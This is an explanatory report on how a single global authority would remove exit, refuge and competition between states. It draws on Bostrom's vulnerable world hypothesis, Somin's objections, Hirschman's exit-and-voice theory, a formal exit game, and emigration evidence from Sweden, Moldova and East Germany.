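# Loss of exit and competition between states under a single global authority

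## The case for a global authority, and what it would remove

A global authority is a body able to impose its decisions on every state and person on Earth, at least in some matters. The matters in which it may do so are its mandate. A global authority with an unlimited mandate is a world state, and one whose mandate covers only stated prohibitions, such as a ban on certain weapons, is an enforcement regime. Arguably neither has ever existed, but the proposals are very old, and many have aimed at ending war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that two equal rulers who quarrel need a third above them to judge between them. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons.

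The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Immanuel Kant's classic objection from 1795, that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" whose laws grow weaker the further they have to reach. Later critics have added an objection that holds even if the authority starts out mild and competent, which is that there would be only one. In the matters its mandate covers, nobody could leave its reach, no other government would compete with it for people or money, and nobody could look across a border to see how life goes under different rules.

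### Bostrom's argument

A newer case for a global authority starts from the dangers of invention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

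Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would discover the method themselves. A ban on the materials would come too late, because every house contains them. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, some would do it, out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen. In the version he calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, and governments confiscate glass and execute people on the spot for keeping it.

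The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the example. If technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition itself, which is the one we live in, has three features:

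- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
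- Motives vary as widely as human motives do. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, and wrote that he had yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend. He added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is a fair objection to the view that the world is growing steadily more fragile. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who worries about a single new technology that nobody foresees. For example, a chart of explosives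 up to 1944 would not have predicted the bombing of Hiroshima. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen calls the rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and thinks people will reach very different views on how to govern the world depending on which one they believe.

Bostrom's case for a global authority rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. He favours slowing particular dangerous lines of research, but stopping technology altogether would mean ending inventive work nearly everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives helps little when one person may be enough to cause the disaster. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The remaining remedies are two kinds of governing capacity that the present world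 lacks. The first, preventive policing, would let a state intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In the extreme form Bostrom describes, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck.

Domestic policing, however, doesn't solve the problem of two nuclear powers that would each gain by striking first, or of countries that leave it to others to cut emissions. Solving these problems requires someone who can compel states, as does dealing with a state that declines to police its own people. Bostrom concludes that with both domestic policing and the power to compel states, the world could withstand most black balls and continue inventing.

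Bostrom's argument bears on exit when a state declines to take part. If one malicious release of an engineered germ could kill billions, a single country that refuses to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, and in a note on laboratory security he says that bad actors could "shop around" for laxer rules. The authority would therefore have to abolish any place where its rules do not apply, which is also the kind of place a fleeing dissident looks for. How much of the dissident's refuge it would have to remove depends on its mandate, which on Bostrom's argument could be quite narrow.

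Near the end of the paper he grants that global governance "could reduce beneficial forms of inter-state competition and diversity", and so create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a sufficiently pernicious ideology or special interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He adds that people might find such a remote institution less legitimate, and that it might be more prone to bureaucratic sclerosis or to drifting away from the public interest. He says somewhat more about surveillance, including that a system built and held in reserve amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism".

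Bostrom says little else about the downsides in a paper of about twenty pages. He states beforehand that he will barely discuss them because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Hanson objected that someone who looks into the far future for unnoticed benefits of governance should look for unnoticed harms too. His objection is a good one. Bostrom's remark about competition, diversity and failure combines several different losses, which need not be equally likely or equally bad.

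### Somin's objection

In *The Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the legal scholar Ilya Somin gives the fullest direct statement of what Bostrom leaves out. Somin supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and he counts nationalism among the greatest evils of the modern world. He opposes a world government because he values migration. He also thinks a world government is very unlikely any time soon, though Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) outlines a quicker route, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence gains so large a lead that it becomes a world government in practice.

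Somin lists three dangers of a world government, each graver and less likely than the last. The first is that it would stifle diversity and competition. The world is far more varied than any one country, so almost any major policy for all of it will badly hurt somebody. Governments now compete for business, investment, trade and productive workers, which gives them some reason to keep taxes and regulation in check and rewards those that find better policies. His examples are Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth and, more recently, the fast-growing economies of East Asia. A world government would face no such pressure and would have hardly any other state to learn from. Somin illustrates this with a plan for a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms, which he thinks a world government could push through. The example is slightly awkward because readers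 who think multinationals pay too little tax will count this as a point in favour of world government.

A global authority would also remove the option of emigrating. Somin calls moving to a better-governed place "foot voting", and considers it better than voting at the ballot box in some crucial respects. One voter has an infinitesimal chance of changing an election and so has little reason to study the issues, while a family that chooses where to live gets what it chooses and so has good reason to learn about the options first. Under an oppressive or corrupt world government, there would be nowhere else to go. Citizens of a democratic one could still vote it out, but democracies adopt bad policies too, and nobody can guarantee that this one would stay democratic. Somin concedes that a world government might remove the barriers that states now put up against migrants, and so let people move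 more freely than they do today. He replies that many governments restrict movement inside their own borders as well. That is true, but the concession deserves more weight than he gives it, because the refuge he wants to protect exists only where another state agrees to let people in.

The last danger is global despotism, at worst a totalitarian state. Somin argues that even a small yearly chance of dictatorship adds up over a century, and that rival free societies have been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes, either by defeating them, as with Nazi Germany, or by setting an example, as with the Soviet bloc. A global regime would have no rivals. He draws on the economist Bryan Caplan, who made the argument at Econlib (2005). Caplan argues that a totalitarian state with free neighbours must either let its future leaders see the outside world, which demoralises them, or fall dangerously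 behind. A global totalitarian state would not face this dilemma. Somin accepts that a federal constitution might reduce some of these dangers, though he doubts it would hold.

Somin would leave most of the problems that a world government is supposed to solve to agreements among a few large powers. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among them could achieve a great deal even if every other country refused to join. This is a sensible answer for emissions, but it fails for an engineered germ, which a single laboratory outside the agreement could make. Somin discusses climate change, financial crises and war between states, but not technology that lets a handful of people kill on a mass scale. He admits that a world government might be the only possible solution to some grave danger, and Bostrom admits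 that such a government could be captured. They disagree less about what the risks are than about how much weight each deserves.

### Exit, voice and the five protections

Much of the vocabulary for weighing the loss comes from *Exit, Voice, and the State*, in which the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) described two active responses to discontent with an organisation: staying and complaining (voice), or taking one's business elsewhere (exit). Someone unhappy at work, for example, can speak to the boss or quit (Lowenstein, 2025). Applied to government, voice means trying to change its conduct by voting, protest, petition or argument, while exit means moving oneself or one's property out of its reach.

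Hirschman left Germany after Hitler took power. In a passage that Heins (2020) quotes, he recalled that effective voice was no longer possible for those who left or those who stayed. He added that the young people who emigrated left behind a severely weakened Jewish community, so exit can save those who leave without helping those who remain.

Someone who moves from Ohio to Texas escapes Ohio's laws but not federal law. This is internal exit, a move between jurisdictions under a common authority. Moving from Texas to Mexico is external exit, because the two share no higher authority. A world state would end external exit for everyone, though it might make internal exit easier.

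Jurisdictional competition is the pressure governments face because people, capital and prestige can go to other governments, or because people can compare one government with another. For example, if a town lets its schools decline while its taxes rise, young families buy houses in the neighbouring town instead, and homeowners who are trying to sell complain to the council. Residents who stay can also put pressure on the council by asking why the neighbouring town is doing better.

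Polycentric governance is an order with many centres of decision that are formally independent and adjust to one another under some shared rules. The term is central to the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, as set out in her *Prize Lecture* for the Nobel award in economics (2009). Allen (2013) separates it from decentralisation, in which a centre has delegated some of its authority and could presumably take it back. A supermarket chain that lets branch managers set their own opening hours is decentralised. Independent shops that share a car park and agree on who clears the snow are polycentric, because no head office can cancel the arrangement. The present world of states is roughly polycentric. A global authority that left most matters to national governments might look similar, but it would be only decentralised if it could take those powers back.

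Five goods that multiple states may supply recur in these arguments, and this report calls them "the five protections". Refuge is having somewhere to flee. Leverage is the influence that people gain over a government because they could leave, even if they never do. Competition is the pressure on governments to perform well or lose people, money and standing to others. Learning is the chance to see what works by comparing places that do things differently. Independent failure means that when one government collapses into misrule (oppression, corruption or persistent incompetence), the others do not collapse with it.

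In a fisheries example from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, every change of policy has a one in ten chance of going wrong. If a single agency regulates the whole coast, one change in ten ruins all of it. If three independent agencies each regulate a stretch, each still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only one time in a thousand. (The original text gives one in a hundred, which is the figure for two agencies.) The chance that at least one stretch goes wrong rises to about 27 per cent, so the coast has some failure more often but is completely ruined far less often. The one in a thousand figure holds only if the agencies fail independently. Three agencies that hire the same consultant may well fail together, and Ostrom treats it as an empirical question whether formally independent centres really act independently.

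Some of the five protections can also survive the loss of others. The communist governments of Eastern Europe kept most of their subjects from leaving, which took away refuge and most leverage. But those subjects still knew something of how people lived in the West, and Somin argues that the West's example played an important part in communism's fall.

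## What exit is and when it restrains a ruler

Refuge and leverage both require somewhere to go, and leverage also requires a ruler who minds when people leave. The Nazi regime, for example, was glad to be rid of the young Jews who fled, so their flight gave nobody influence over it. People can also have leverage without emigrating, so the number of emigrants is a poor guide to how much people would lose under a global authority.

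### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman first set out his theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which deals mostly with firms and other organisations in decline. When customers or members leave, revenue or membership falls, and managers have to find out what went wrong. When people complain instead, managers hear about the problem directly. In the book, loyalty is an attachment that makes people stay and complain even though they could leave.

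In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Robert Taylor finds two theses in Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that are in tension. The better-known one is that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave. If a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to fight for it. The other thesis is that complaints work best when the people making them can credibly threaten to leave. Taylor suspects that making exit easier at first hurts the most vulnerable, because only the better-off can use it, and starts to help them once it is easy enough for them to use too.

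In his 1978 essay, Hirschman turned to the state, starting with stateless societies. One example is the Nambikuara of central Brazil. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss reported in 1944 that Nambikuara families would leave and join another band if they thought their chief kept too many women for himself or handled a food shortage badly. Hirschman argues that where people routinely settle their quarrels by leaving, large centralised societies do not emerge and voice remains undeveloped. He adds that these societies were no match for the more powerful societies without exit that arose elsewhere. Having a state at all seems to require some difficulty in leaving, so a defender of exit can hardly want leaving to be effortless.

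By the eighteenth century European rulers had largely stopped regions from breaking away, but trade and finance were creating wealth that could cross borders. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money that let a merchant send his wealth abroad without leaving a trace. He thought rulers who could no longer seize such wealth had to govern more wisely than they had intended. Adam Smith made a narrower point about taxes, which was that a landowner cannot move his land, but the owner of "stock", meaning capital, "is properly a citizen of the world" and will take it elsewhere to avoid a prying tax collector. The French economist Turgot had a similar hope for the movement of people. In a letter of 1778 that Hirschman quotes, he wrote that the asylum America offered to the oppressed would oblige European governments to be just and enlightened.

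Hirschman was less enthusiastic about exit. He argued that in his own time owners of capital often moved it abroad, or threatened to, in order to block taxes on excessive privileges and other social reforms. He expected owners in the largest and most powerful countries, where they feel that there is "no place else to go", to defend their interests in public argument and to make concessions. A world state would put every owner of capital in that position. The loss of exit would therefore also remove this way of blocking reforms, which many people would welcome.

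### When a threat to leave works

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's verbal theory into a mathematical game between a government and a citizen, or a group of citizens who act as one. Before the game starts, the government has taken something from the citizen, such as money or a civil right, that is worth 1. She can leave, complain, or put up with it. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

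The outcome depends on three quantities. E is what leaving is worth to her, where staying and accepting the loss is worth 0. L is what her loyalty is worth to the government, for example because she invests, pays taxes or supports it politically. Finally, c is what she loses by complaining, which can range from an afternoon spent writing letters to a prison sentence.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
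|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She puts up with the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game starts at the end, after she has complained and the government has ignored her. By then she has lost c whether she leaves or stays, so she leaves if E > 0 and stays otherwise. The government can foresee this. If she would stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her, however much it values her loyalty. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way. The government therefore gives way only if she prefers leaving to putting up with the loss (E > 0) and her loyalty is worth more to it than what it took (L > 1).

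Suppose complaining lowers her payoff by 0.2. With L at 1.5 and E at 0.4, the government would rather have her loyalty (1.5) than what it took (1). She complains, gets her 1 back, and ends up with 0.8, twice what she would get by leaving. Now suppose the last country willing to take her disappears, and E falls to −0.3. The government values her loyalty as much as before, but it knows she will stay whatever it does. Complaining would leave her with −0.2, so she keeps quiet and gets 0. If E is 0.4 again but L is only 0.6, the government would rather keep what it took than have her loyalty, so she leaves without complaining and gets 0.4.

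These numbers show why refuge and leverage need separate accounts. When the government does not need her, closing the exit costs her 0.4, which is simply what leaving was worth. When the government does need her, closing the exit costs her 0.8, although she would never have left. (A very attractive exit can also make her give up on voice. If E were 0.9 she would leave at once, even though the government would have given way. Clark and colleagues think this helps to explain why rich people under repressive regimes so often emigrate.)

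In an extended version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. If it depends on a citizen who can credibly threaten to leave, it takes nothing, because it would have to give back what it took or lose her. She keeps the whole 1, and an outside observer sees neither protest nor emigration. People with no exit are also quiet, because complaining would get them nowhere. Clark and colleagues warn against inferring from people's silence in China or North Korea that their governments do not depend on them. East Germany's government also seemed independent of its citizens until a way out opened in 1989.

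This leverage protects the people who have it, but not necessarily anyone else. According to Clark and colleagues, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 preyed on the general population but were responsive to industries that relied on sophisticated technology and highly skilled people, who could go elsewhere. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' investment less, so their threat to leave influences it less. If a government has taken an unfair advantage away from the people threatening to leave, the public is better off when it does not give in.

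Clark and colleagues assume in their game that L is always positive, which leaves out the troublesome dissident, whom a government may well prefer to have abroad. Hirschman notes that authoritarian regimes often let dissidents emigrate or even deport them, and that this strengthens the regime in the short run. For dissidents, exit is mostly a refuge, so a theory of exit as leverage explains little of what they would lose without it.

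Bluffing is the one way people without an exit can gain in this game. If the government cannot tell who is able to leave, it may give way to some people who cannot. A world state would make bluffing harder, since everyone would know that nobody could emigrate.

### What counts as leaving

Clark and colleagues conclude that voice is powerful only when citizens can also exit, but they define exit broadly. For them a citizen exits whenever she denies the government her loyalty, whether by emigrating, voting against it, abstaining, changing parties, moving her savings or working less. On this definition a world state with free elections would leave everyone some exit. A voter who has a decent opposition party to turn to has an E above 0, and a government that badly needs her vote may have an L above 1. The conclusion is then roughly that rulers give way only to people who can withhold something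 the rulers need. This is plausible, but it does not show that the inhabitants of a world state would be helpless.

Taylor counts voting as voice, which is closer to ordinary usage. Under either label, a vote is not a full substitute for being able to leave for another country, because a government can take the vote away completely by cancelling elections. It can also close its borders, but it cannot abolish the country on the other side, and some people will still get across. In a world state, most of the remaining ways to withhold loyalty would exist only as long as the government tolerated them.

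The game also makes a debatable assumption about protest, that it harms the government equally whether or not the government gives way. The harm therefore has no effect on the government's decision. Suppose instead that the protest continues until the government gives way, and that holding out reduces the government's payoff by p. If people cannot leave, the government gets L from giving way and 1 + L − p from holding out, so it gives way if p is above 1. A long enough general strike could therefore succeed even if nobody can emigrate. Clark and colleagues might well classify a strike as exit, but it needs no second country. The strikers must be willing to continue despite their own losses, and the game does not explain why they would be.

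### The reply from voice

Leonard Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that recent work on exit ignores how people come to act together, and that having no way out is one reason they do.

If enough people join a protest, they win with little danger to each of them, but if too few join, they lose and suffer for it. Each person's decision therefore depends on what she expects the others to do, and these expectations can change quickly. Suppose a dictator raises the price of water fivefold. Everyone needs water, and nobody can find a cheaper supplier. People can guess that their neighbours are just as desperate, so some take to the streets, which makes it safer for others to follow. If the better-off half of the town had been able to dig private wells, they would probably have done that instead, and the rest might have stayed at home.

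Schoppa also argues that people who cannot easily move build long-standing ties with neighbours and colleagues, which organisers can later draw on, and that protest gives the government information. Rulers often do not know how much a policy hurts or how well a group can organise, and a few small demonstrations may persuade them to back down long before there is any danger of a revolution. This information matters even to rulers who care only about revenue, since a ruler who taxes peasants until they eat their seed corn will have nothing to tax next year.

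Schoppa concludes that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and worst in the wide range in between, where people neither leave nor organise. Taylor also expects a dip in the middle, at least for the most vulnerable, but he wants to make exit easy enough for everyone to use, while Schoppa warns that a little more choice may just deprive protests of their supporters. Schoppa presents his pattern as an argument and calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

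For most people today, emigration is possible but very difficult, which puts them in Schoppa's bad zone. If he is right, by removing exit a world state would move them to the end of the scale where protest is strongest, and some of them might gain more influence than they lost. This is a serious objection to the assumption that less exit always means less power.

Voice works much better where people can speak freely. Guillermo O'Donnell, in *On the Fruitful Convergences of Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, draws on his research and daily life in Argentina during its most repressive years. He argues that people must be able to talk to one another, which he calls "horizontal voice", before they can use other kinds of voice. If neighbours are afraid even to mention the price of water, none of them can tell how many would join a protest. Informers could prevent these conversations, and so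 could the constant recording that Bostrom describes in his extreme case. The few who protest anyway go to prison, and the government uses what it learns from them mainly to make more arrests.

North Koreans have almost no way out, and they do not protest openly. Schoppa gives examples of protest working in autocracies, such as peasants who could rarely overthrow their rulers but sometimes won lower taxes through brief rebellions. But those rulers could not watch every village. Having no way out gives people a strong motive to act together, but a sufficiently repressive government can still stop them. The argument that voice can replace exit is therefore weakest under the most repressive governments, where people most need refuge.

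### Exit as protection from arbitrary power

So far, this section has described exit as a way to get better treatment. Some philosophers think the ability to leave matters even when the government behaves well and nobody wants to go.

Taylor belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as immunity from arbitrary power. He adopts the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere in certain of the other's choices at will and with impunity. A foreman who has this ability dominates a worker with no other job to go to, even if he treats her kindly, because she depends on his remaining kind. To prevent domination by the state, Pettit relies mainly on voice, through elections, courts and citizens who are ready to protest. Taylor argues that exit can also prevent domination, either by itself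 or by making complaints more effective. It does so only if the law permits people to leave, they have the means to leave, and the abuser loses something when they do.

On this view even a kind world state could dominate its inhabitants. Only elections, courts and protest would restrain its rulers, and if these stopped working, people would live at their rulers' mercy even in years when the rulers did nothing wrong. More officials to protect them might not help much. Taylor argues, in writing about labour inspectors, that officials who defend the weak need wide discretion, which they can also abuse. He cites Kant's warning about a world state and prefers free trade and free migration between countries, partly because migration offers a refuge to people under authoritarian regimes.

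Taylor also concedes that leaving a country is currently so hard for everyone except major corporations and a global elite that exit does little to discipline nation-states outside narrow areas such as corporate taxation. If so, most people already live under a government they cannot realistically leave. A world state would therefore take away less of their freedom to leave than the theory suggests at first, though those who could have escaped with great difficulty would lose their last resort.

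### The right to emigrate

Daniel Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, finds three grounds for a right to leave one's state's territory. One is the protection of basic rights. People who face persecution or severe poverty must be able to seek safety elsewhere. But this ground alone would not give Norwegians, whose basic rights are safe, a right to leave, and most people think Norway would be wrong to ban emigration.

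Another ground is freedom, including the freedom to live where one likes. This covers the Norwegians, but it implies that a ban on leaving matters less the bigger the country is. Sharp imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and Greater Canada then bans emigration. Canadians can now move around a much larger area, yet the ban seems in one respect no less wrong than it would have been in the old Canada.

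Sharp explains this with his remaining ground, social equality. Officials have power over citizens that citizens do not have over them. Democracy reduces this inequality but does not remove it, since representatives still have far more power than voters, and the wealthy have more influence than the poor. Someone who emigrates escapes the unequal relationship, and the option to emigrate also matters to those who stay. Sharp compares an unequal marriage in a society that bans divorce with one in a society where divorce is easy and carries no stigma. The wife who could get a divorce is in a much better position, even if she never asks for one.

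Sharp answers the objection that emigrants merely exchange one state for another by arguing that being tied to a particular master is worse than having to have some master. A worker who must take a job somewhere is still better off if she can leave her current boss. He adds that some states subordinate people much less than others, and that a threat to emigrate can be credible even if the destination is no more equal, because people move for many reasons. These are good replies, but they all depend on there being at least two states.

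A world state would affect Sharp's three grounds differently. Freedom of movement might well improve, as Somin concedes. Someone whose province violated her basic rights might find safety in another province, but nobody could flee from the global authority. Equality would suffer most, because nobody could end the relationship between the authority's officials and everyone else. In a footnote, Sharp accepts that his view gives some reason to prefer a world of states to a world state, but he doubts that it is decisive, because a world state might bring larger benefits, including more equality in other respects.

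It is less clear that a world state would violate anyone's right to leave. Greater Canada stops people at the border, but a world state has no outer border, and perhaps the wrong lies in the stopping. Sharp partly anticipates this by considering a state that surrounds itself with an impassable wall and posts no guards. It would not have to threaten anyone, but it would still seem to wrong the people inside. But somebody built that wall to keep them in. If countries merged to stop a weapon that could kill billions, nobody need have intended to trap anyone, and "prison" seems the wrong word for the result. The inhabitants would still have lost a protection, whether or not anyone had violated a right.

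Sharp argues that a right to leave is merely formal unless at least one state will admit the person and offer her a decent life. Permission to move to North Korea would not make anyone less subject to her own government. By this standard, many people have no effective right to emigrate even now, because no decent country will take them, and Sharp holds the countries that exclude them partly responsible. A world constitution that let everyone live wherever they liked would improve these people's position, but even if it also gave them a right to leave the authority's territory, they would have nowhere to go. If the global authority enforced only a ban on certain weapons, a dissident could still flee from one national government to another, and only people who wanted those weapons would face the same ruler everywhere.

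## Evidence on emigration and the conduct of governments

The exit game suggests that the chance to leave can improve government, while Hirschman and Schoppa warn that it can weaken protest. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger because bad government also makes people emigrate. The countries that people leave most could have the worst governments even if emigration was slowly improving those governments. Researchers therefore look for causes of emigration that are unrelated to government, such as the weather.

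### Swedish emigration and local politics

About 1.3 million Swedes, equal to a quarter of the average population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920. Most went to the United States, which let them in freely. Swedish elites worried about the losses and kept proposing restrictions, but none took effect. In the same decades, Swedes founded a strong trade union movement and the Social Democratic Party, which went on to dominate the country's politics. Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, examined whether emigration had helped these movements grow.

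Karadja and Prawitz used frost to estimate how emigration affected local politics. Cold weather ruined harvests in the 1860s, and bad frosts drove more people abroad if they lived near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled nearly all the emigrant traffic. Emigrants later sent tickets home to their relatives, so places that lost many people early went on losing them for decades. If two villages had equally bad frosts, the one closer to a port should have lost more people, for a reason that has little to do with its politics. The study compared about 2,400 municipalities and controlled separately for frost and for distance to a port, in case either affected politics directly.

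In Swedish municipalities where emigration was twice as high, membership of the labour movement (the unions and the Social Democrats) was 2.3 percentage points higher between 1900 and 1920, which is the difference between an average municipality and one at the 90th percentile. Ten per cent more emigration raised the left's share of the vote between 1911 and 1921 by 1.2 points, and turnout by 0.8 points. Doubling emigration also raised local welfare spending per head in 1919, the first year of equal voting, by about 40 per cent of the average. Emigration had already raised this spending in 1918, when a rich resident's vote could count up to 40 times as much as a poor one's. Wealthy Swedes therefore seem to have made concessions while they still controlled the budget.

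Emigration seems to have helped unions gain members by giving workers leverage over their employers. Employers fired, evicted and blacklisted union members, and a worker with relatives in America could risk joining because he had somewhere to go if he lost his job. But emigration also seems to have raised wages and sped up the growth of industry, which may explain part of the result. Karadja and Prawitz do not claim to have isolated one cause. American ideas probably mattered less, since free churches and temperance lodges, which both owed a great deal to American influence, gained no members from emigration.

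Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) disputes these findings in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment on the study. He argues that the combination of frost and a nearby port predicts emigration too weakly, that the emigration figures contain serious errors, and that the study omits migration within Sweden. He reports that correcting any one of the problems he identifies makes the relationship disappear. Karadja and Prawitz answered an earlier draft of the comment in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom’s “Exit, Voice and Political Change”* (2020). They describe two tests that showed no bias from measurement error, and object that his extra controls remove much of the variation their method needs.

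The Swedish finding is therefore weaker evidence than its precise figures make it seem. Also, if workers gained some of their bargaining power because they could move within Sweden, to Stockholm, a world state would not necessarily take that part away.

### Emigration and democracy in other countries

Across developing countries, more emigration seems to lead to more democracy. Docquier, Lodigiani and colleagues (2014), in *Emigration and democracy*, compared up to 99 countries in 2005 and also followed countries in five-year steps from 1985 to 2010. Because bad government can itself cause emigration, they predicted each country's emigration from factors such as its distance from rich countries, its population and the languages it shares with them. In the long run, a country with 10 percentage points more of its people living in rich countries scores about 12 to 15 points higher on standard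 democracy indices, rescaled to 0–100. The gain is about 2 to 4 points after five years, and the full effect takes 20 to 25 years.

Distance from rich countries may affect politics in ways other than through emigration, such as television or diplomatic pressure. When Docquier and colleagues control for geography or region, the effect of emigration on the Polity index is no longer statistically significant, but the effect on both Freedom House indices still is. They also measure the total effect of emigration, which combines any leverage over governments with the effects of money sent home, lobbying from abroad and new ideas.

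Hardly anyone emigrated from Moldova before the Russian financial crisis of 1998. By 2009, more than 300,000 people had left, out of a population of 3.6 million. About 40 per cent of them went to the West and 60 per cent to the East, mainly Russia. In *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy*, Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues compared 848 communities, controlling for how each had voted before the emigration.

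The Communist Party's vote in July 2009, when it lost power, depended on where emigrants had gone but had no clear relationship to their total number. The Communist vote was about 0.6 percentage points lower for every 1 per cent of a community's population that had gone west, and about 0.4 points higher for every 1 per cent that had gone east, though the eastern effect had faded by the next election. Within the West, emigration to full democracies cut the Communist vote by about 1.3 points for every 1 per cent of the population, while emigration to "flawed" democracies such as Italy had no statistically significant effect.

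Leverage does not explain this well, because if the Communists had been afraid of losing people, their destination should hardly have mattered. Barsbai and colleagues think emigrants passed on what they had learned abroad. The effect appeared only after 2005, as the volume of international calls to Moldova more than tripled. One emigrant in Italy phoned her family and neighbours before the election to warn them against Communist campaigners who came with vodka and sacks of potatoes. Docquier and colleagues cite a similar finding that foreign students promoted democracy at home if they had studied in democratic countries.

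The Moldovan result is mostly evidence for the value of learning about other governments, and it depends on some of them being better than the one at home. A world state could let every Moldovan work in Lisbon, but if Lisbon and Moldova had the same government, emigrants would have much less to tell their families about how Lisbon is governed.

### Emigration as a safety valve

Other scholars share Hirschman's view that autocrats can gain by letting the discontented go. Barsbai and colleagues note that people have made this argument about Cuba and about Mexico, where emigration may have eased the pressure for reform. Miller and Peters, in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, add that emigration can leave an autocrat with a more loyal population and bring in money from abroad. It also risks showing his citizens how democracies work.

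Gest (2026), in *The Democratic Drain*, makes the broadest recent case that emigration helps autocrats. Using Gallup polls from some 120 countries, Gest finds that dissatisfaction with governance is among the strongest predictors of wanting to leave. Those who leave tend to be educated and to favour democracy, so the opposition loses voters, organisers and donors. Razin (2025), in *Migration and Regime Change*, finds that democratic decline increases emigration, and argues that this emigration makes it harder for democracy to recover.

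The polls are good evidence about who wants to leave but much weaker evidence about what happens to a country afterwards. The UnPopulist's *Does Immigration Lead to ‘Democratic Drain’ and Illiberalism in Native Countries?* objects that a third factor, such as a weak economy, could cause both emigration and authoritarian victories, and that Gest never estimates the size of the effect. In Hungary, one of Gest's main examples, citizens can move freely to richer countries in the European Union, and they still voted Viktor Orbán out, though only after he had won four elections in a row.

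Moldova probably had a democratic drain too. Only 12 per cent of the emigrants who voted at embassies in 2005 chose the Communists, compared with 46 per cent of voters overall. Their absence must have cost the opposition votes at home, but by 2009 their phone calls to people in Moldova seem to have won it more votes than it had lost. An autocrat who could block those calls might have kept the electoral advantage of having these voters abroad.

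### East Germany

East Germany was an early example of Hirschman's theory and later led him to revise it. *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives West German figures of 129,245 arrivals from the East in 1949 and 331,390 in 1953, the year Soviet troops crushed a workers' uprising. At least three million people moved west between the end of the war and 1961. Many were young, well-educated people whom the East German government badly wanted to keep.

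According to the exit game, a government that needs people who can leave should give way to them. East Germany's government instead made leaving illegal in 1952 and fortified the border with West Germany. People could still cross from East to West Berlin, so in August 1961 it built the Wall. The game leaves out the option of blocking exit. A ruler who needs his people can treat them better, but he can also lock them in, and the more he needs them, the stronger his reason to do so.

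After 1961 most of the people who left East Germany legally were pensioners, sick or disabled. The government also sold political prisoners to West Germany, 1,105 of them in 1983 and 2,236 in 1984 according to Chronik der Mauer, an online chronicle of the Berlin Wall. By 1983 the government was close to bankruptcy and needed West German loans, and the Soviet Union was pressing it to sign an international agreement with clauses on reuniting families. In September 1983 it gave people with relatives abroad the right to apply for an exit visa.

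Time's *East Germany All but Closing the Door* reported in 1984 that 25,400 people had left for West Germany in the first four months of that year, more than three times as many as in 1983. Erich Honecker, the party leader, was apparently trying to get rid of dissidents, church activists and malcontents. He then cut departures from 9,800 in April to 1,100 in May.

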